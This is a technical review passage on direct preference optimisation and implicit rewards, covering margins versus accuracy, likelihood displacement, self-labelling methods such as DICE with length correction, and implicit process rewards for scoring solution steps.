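*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) compared margins with accuracy on arithmetic problems, where a program can check the answers. The study trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. One run used random pairs, and another used the model's own judgments to pair the best correct solution with the worst incorrect one. Accuracy was 10.6% before training and ended at 29.6% with the random pairs and 34.9% with the judged pairs. It stopped improving halfway through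 the first run and three-quarters of the way through the second, but margins grew throughout both.

They also trained on school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset that the model always solved, so both solutions in each pair were correct and differed only in quality. Preferring the solution in which the model had been more certain of each next token produced the largest margins and raised accuracy from 67.8% to 71.2%. Using a larger model's judgments instead made the margin rise more steadily and raised accuracy to 75.5%. The pairs labelled by certainty are probably easier for the policy to separate because the labels come from its own probabilities, so a large margin may mean only that the two responses were easy to tell apart.

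Unreliable labels also limited how far the policy could safely move from the reference model. When Hiss and colleagues used the small model's own judgments to label solutions to easy arithmetic problems, training with β = 0.1 cut accuracy on harder problems from 10.6% to 5.1%. Training with β = 5, which kept the policy much closer to the reference model, raised accuracy to 13.6%.

### Why ranking fixed pairs well is not enough

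Reward accuracy is averaged over responses in a dataset, while win rate is averaged over responses the policy generates. The two can diverge when likelihood displacement moves probability to responses outside the dataset.

In the following invented example, a prompt has three possible responses. "Good" beats a comparison answer 70% of the time and "weak" beats it 40% of the time. The only preference pair is "good" over "weak". The third response, "unseen", is not in the data and wins 10% of the time. With β = 0.1, training might go like this:

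| Stage | Good | Weak | Unseen | Margin | Reward accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 | tie | 44.5% |
| Early | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 100% | 49.0% |
| Late | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 100% | 22.3% |

The win rate rises and then falls, as in the training runs. Reward accuracy and likelihood ranking accuracy are both 100% at both later stages, and the margin is four times larger in the worse model. By the late stage, "unseen" has the highest implicit reward, at +0.14, compared with −0.06 for "good".

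Rafailov and colleagues produced a similar shift in a small recurrent network trained on a single labelled pair from an artificial task with three choices at each step. DPO, IPO and SLiC all made both sequences in the pair less probable and moved substantial probability to sequences outside it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise attributes over-optimisation to a loss that does not fully account for unseen responses, and proposes a regularisation term to correct this.

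Testing on the policy's own outputs would not remove the problem entirely. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a policy can have a lower DPO loss and a lower win rate, even when both are averaged over pairs that include the policy's own samples. This can happen because the loss is low whenever the implicit reward accurately predicts which response people choose, while the win rate is high only when they choose the policy's response.

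### Training on labels from the implicit reward

If the implicit reward can identify the better of a policy's own outputs, training the policy on the labels it produces should improve the policy. Two studies from 2024 tested this and reached different conclusions.

Lin and colleagues (*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*) trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback. They then had the model write responses to new prompts and labelled those responses for further DPO, using either the model's implicit reward or an explicit reward model trained on the same data. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

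| Source of labels | After first DPO | After one more round | After two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Labels from the explicit model added 3.8 points, while labels from the implicit reward added 1.0, which is about the sampling error on this benchmark.

Chen and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, reported much larger gains from their own self-labelling method, DICE, with 16 sampled responses to each prompt. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after two rounds:

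| Further training | Zephyr 7B Beta | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| DPO on the original pairs, resetting the reference model each round | 4.6% | 22.5% |
| Own outputs, labelled by prompting the model to act as a judge | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| Own outputs, labelled by implicit reward (DICE) | 20.7% | 27.6% |

But DICE also corrects the implicit reward for length and mixes in pairs from the original dataset, usually in equal numbers. Without the correction, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted α per character from the score, and searched for the α that brought the average length difference close to zero. At α = 0.023, the preferred responses were on average 21 characters shorter.

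On Zephyr, one round with the plain implicit reward and no original pairs raised the win rate only from 12.7% to 13.3%. Adding the length penalty raised it to 18.9%, adding the original pairs to 15.9%, and adding both to 19.0%. Doubling the penalty lowered it to 14–15%, as the model's answers became very short.

This largely reconciles the two studies. Lin and colleagues' implicit reward has no length term, and their gain of 1.0 point is close to the 0.6 points that DICE achieved without its additions. The labels seem to contain useful information once the length effect is gone, because they also improved models trained with IPO, a hinge loss and KTO. No experiment has given an explicit reward model the same length correction and compared the resulting policies.

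Chen and colleagues compared the labels themselves. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on about nine times as much. They conclude that implicit rewards have an advantage on a model's own outputs. However, the pairs came from DICE's training set, which consists of the responses with the highest and lowest length-corrected implicit rewards. Random pairs would make a fairer test, because the implicit reward already scored these responses far apart, while the explicit models may have scored them similarly.

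Chen and colleagues also saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. This may be because DICE replaces the reference model after each round, so the next score measures only what the latest round changed. The policy that produces the second round's score was trained largely on the first round's labels, and outside judgments enter directly only through the original pairs. Replacing the reference model also returns every margin to zero at the start of a round, as *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes, so a smaller margin in a later round doesn't mean that the model has become worse at ranking.

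### Scoring the steps of a solution

A process reward scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward scores only the finished answer. Step labels are expensive, so Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained an implicit reward on whether complete solutions were correct and then used it to score partial ones. They justify this with the identity

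$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\left[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

The left side is the implicit reward of the first $t$ steps. The right side is a kind of average of the final implicit reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. This average is close to the ordinary average when β is large and to the highest possible final reward when β is small. A step's score is the change in this quantity when the step is added.

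The identity holds for any two language models that can produce the same text, because $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is the ratio of their probabilities. The identity is therefore not evidence that the scores reflect correct reasoning.

The scores worked well for choosing among complete solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each, then ranked up to 64 solutions to each test problem by their lowest-scoring steps and picked the top one. Their models beat a version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling continuations to see whether they reach the right answer. Collecting those labels and training on them took about 39 times as much computation as Yuan and colleagues' method.

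Being good at choosing solutions did not make the models good at writing them. Only the version trained with KTO improved as a policy, and it was the worst at choosing.

The scores may also be less reliable for individual steps than for whole solutions. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that training on final answers determines only a solution's total score, so many ways of dividing that total among the steps fit equally well. Their alternative keeps the log-ratio but trains the score of every partial solution, divided by its length, to predict whether the final answer will be correct. They tested it with Qwen3-0.6B, partly on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding where a solution goes wrong.

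| Training method | Finding errors (F1 score) | Choosing among complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8 | 25.1% |
| Final answers only | 25.4 | 26.3% |
| Every partial solution | 39.1 | 28.1% |

The new training made a large difference to finding errors but a small one to choosing solutions, as expected if the total was already fairly accurate but its division among steps was not. For comparison, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists averages of 36.4 for a 1.5B model and 42.1 for a 7B model, both trained on step labels, and 73.5 for a stronger 7B model.

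The accuracy of step scores matters most when they guide training. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes PRIME, which uses implicit rewards for individual tokens to update the policy during reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues used step scores this way, the policy's average accuracy was 14.0% with the DPO-trained scores and 16.3% with the scores trained on partial solutions.
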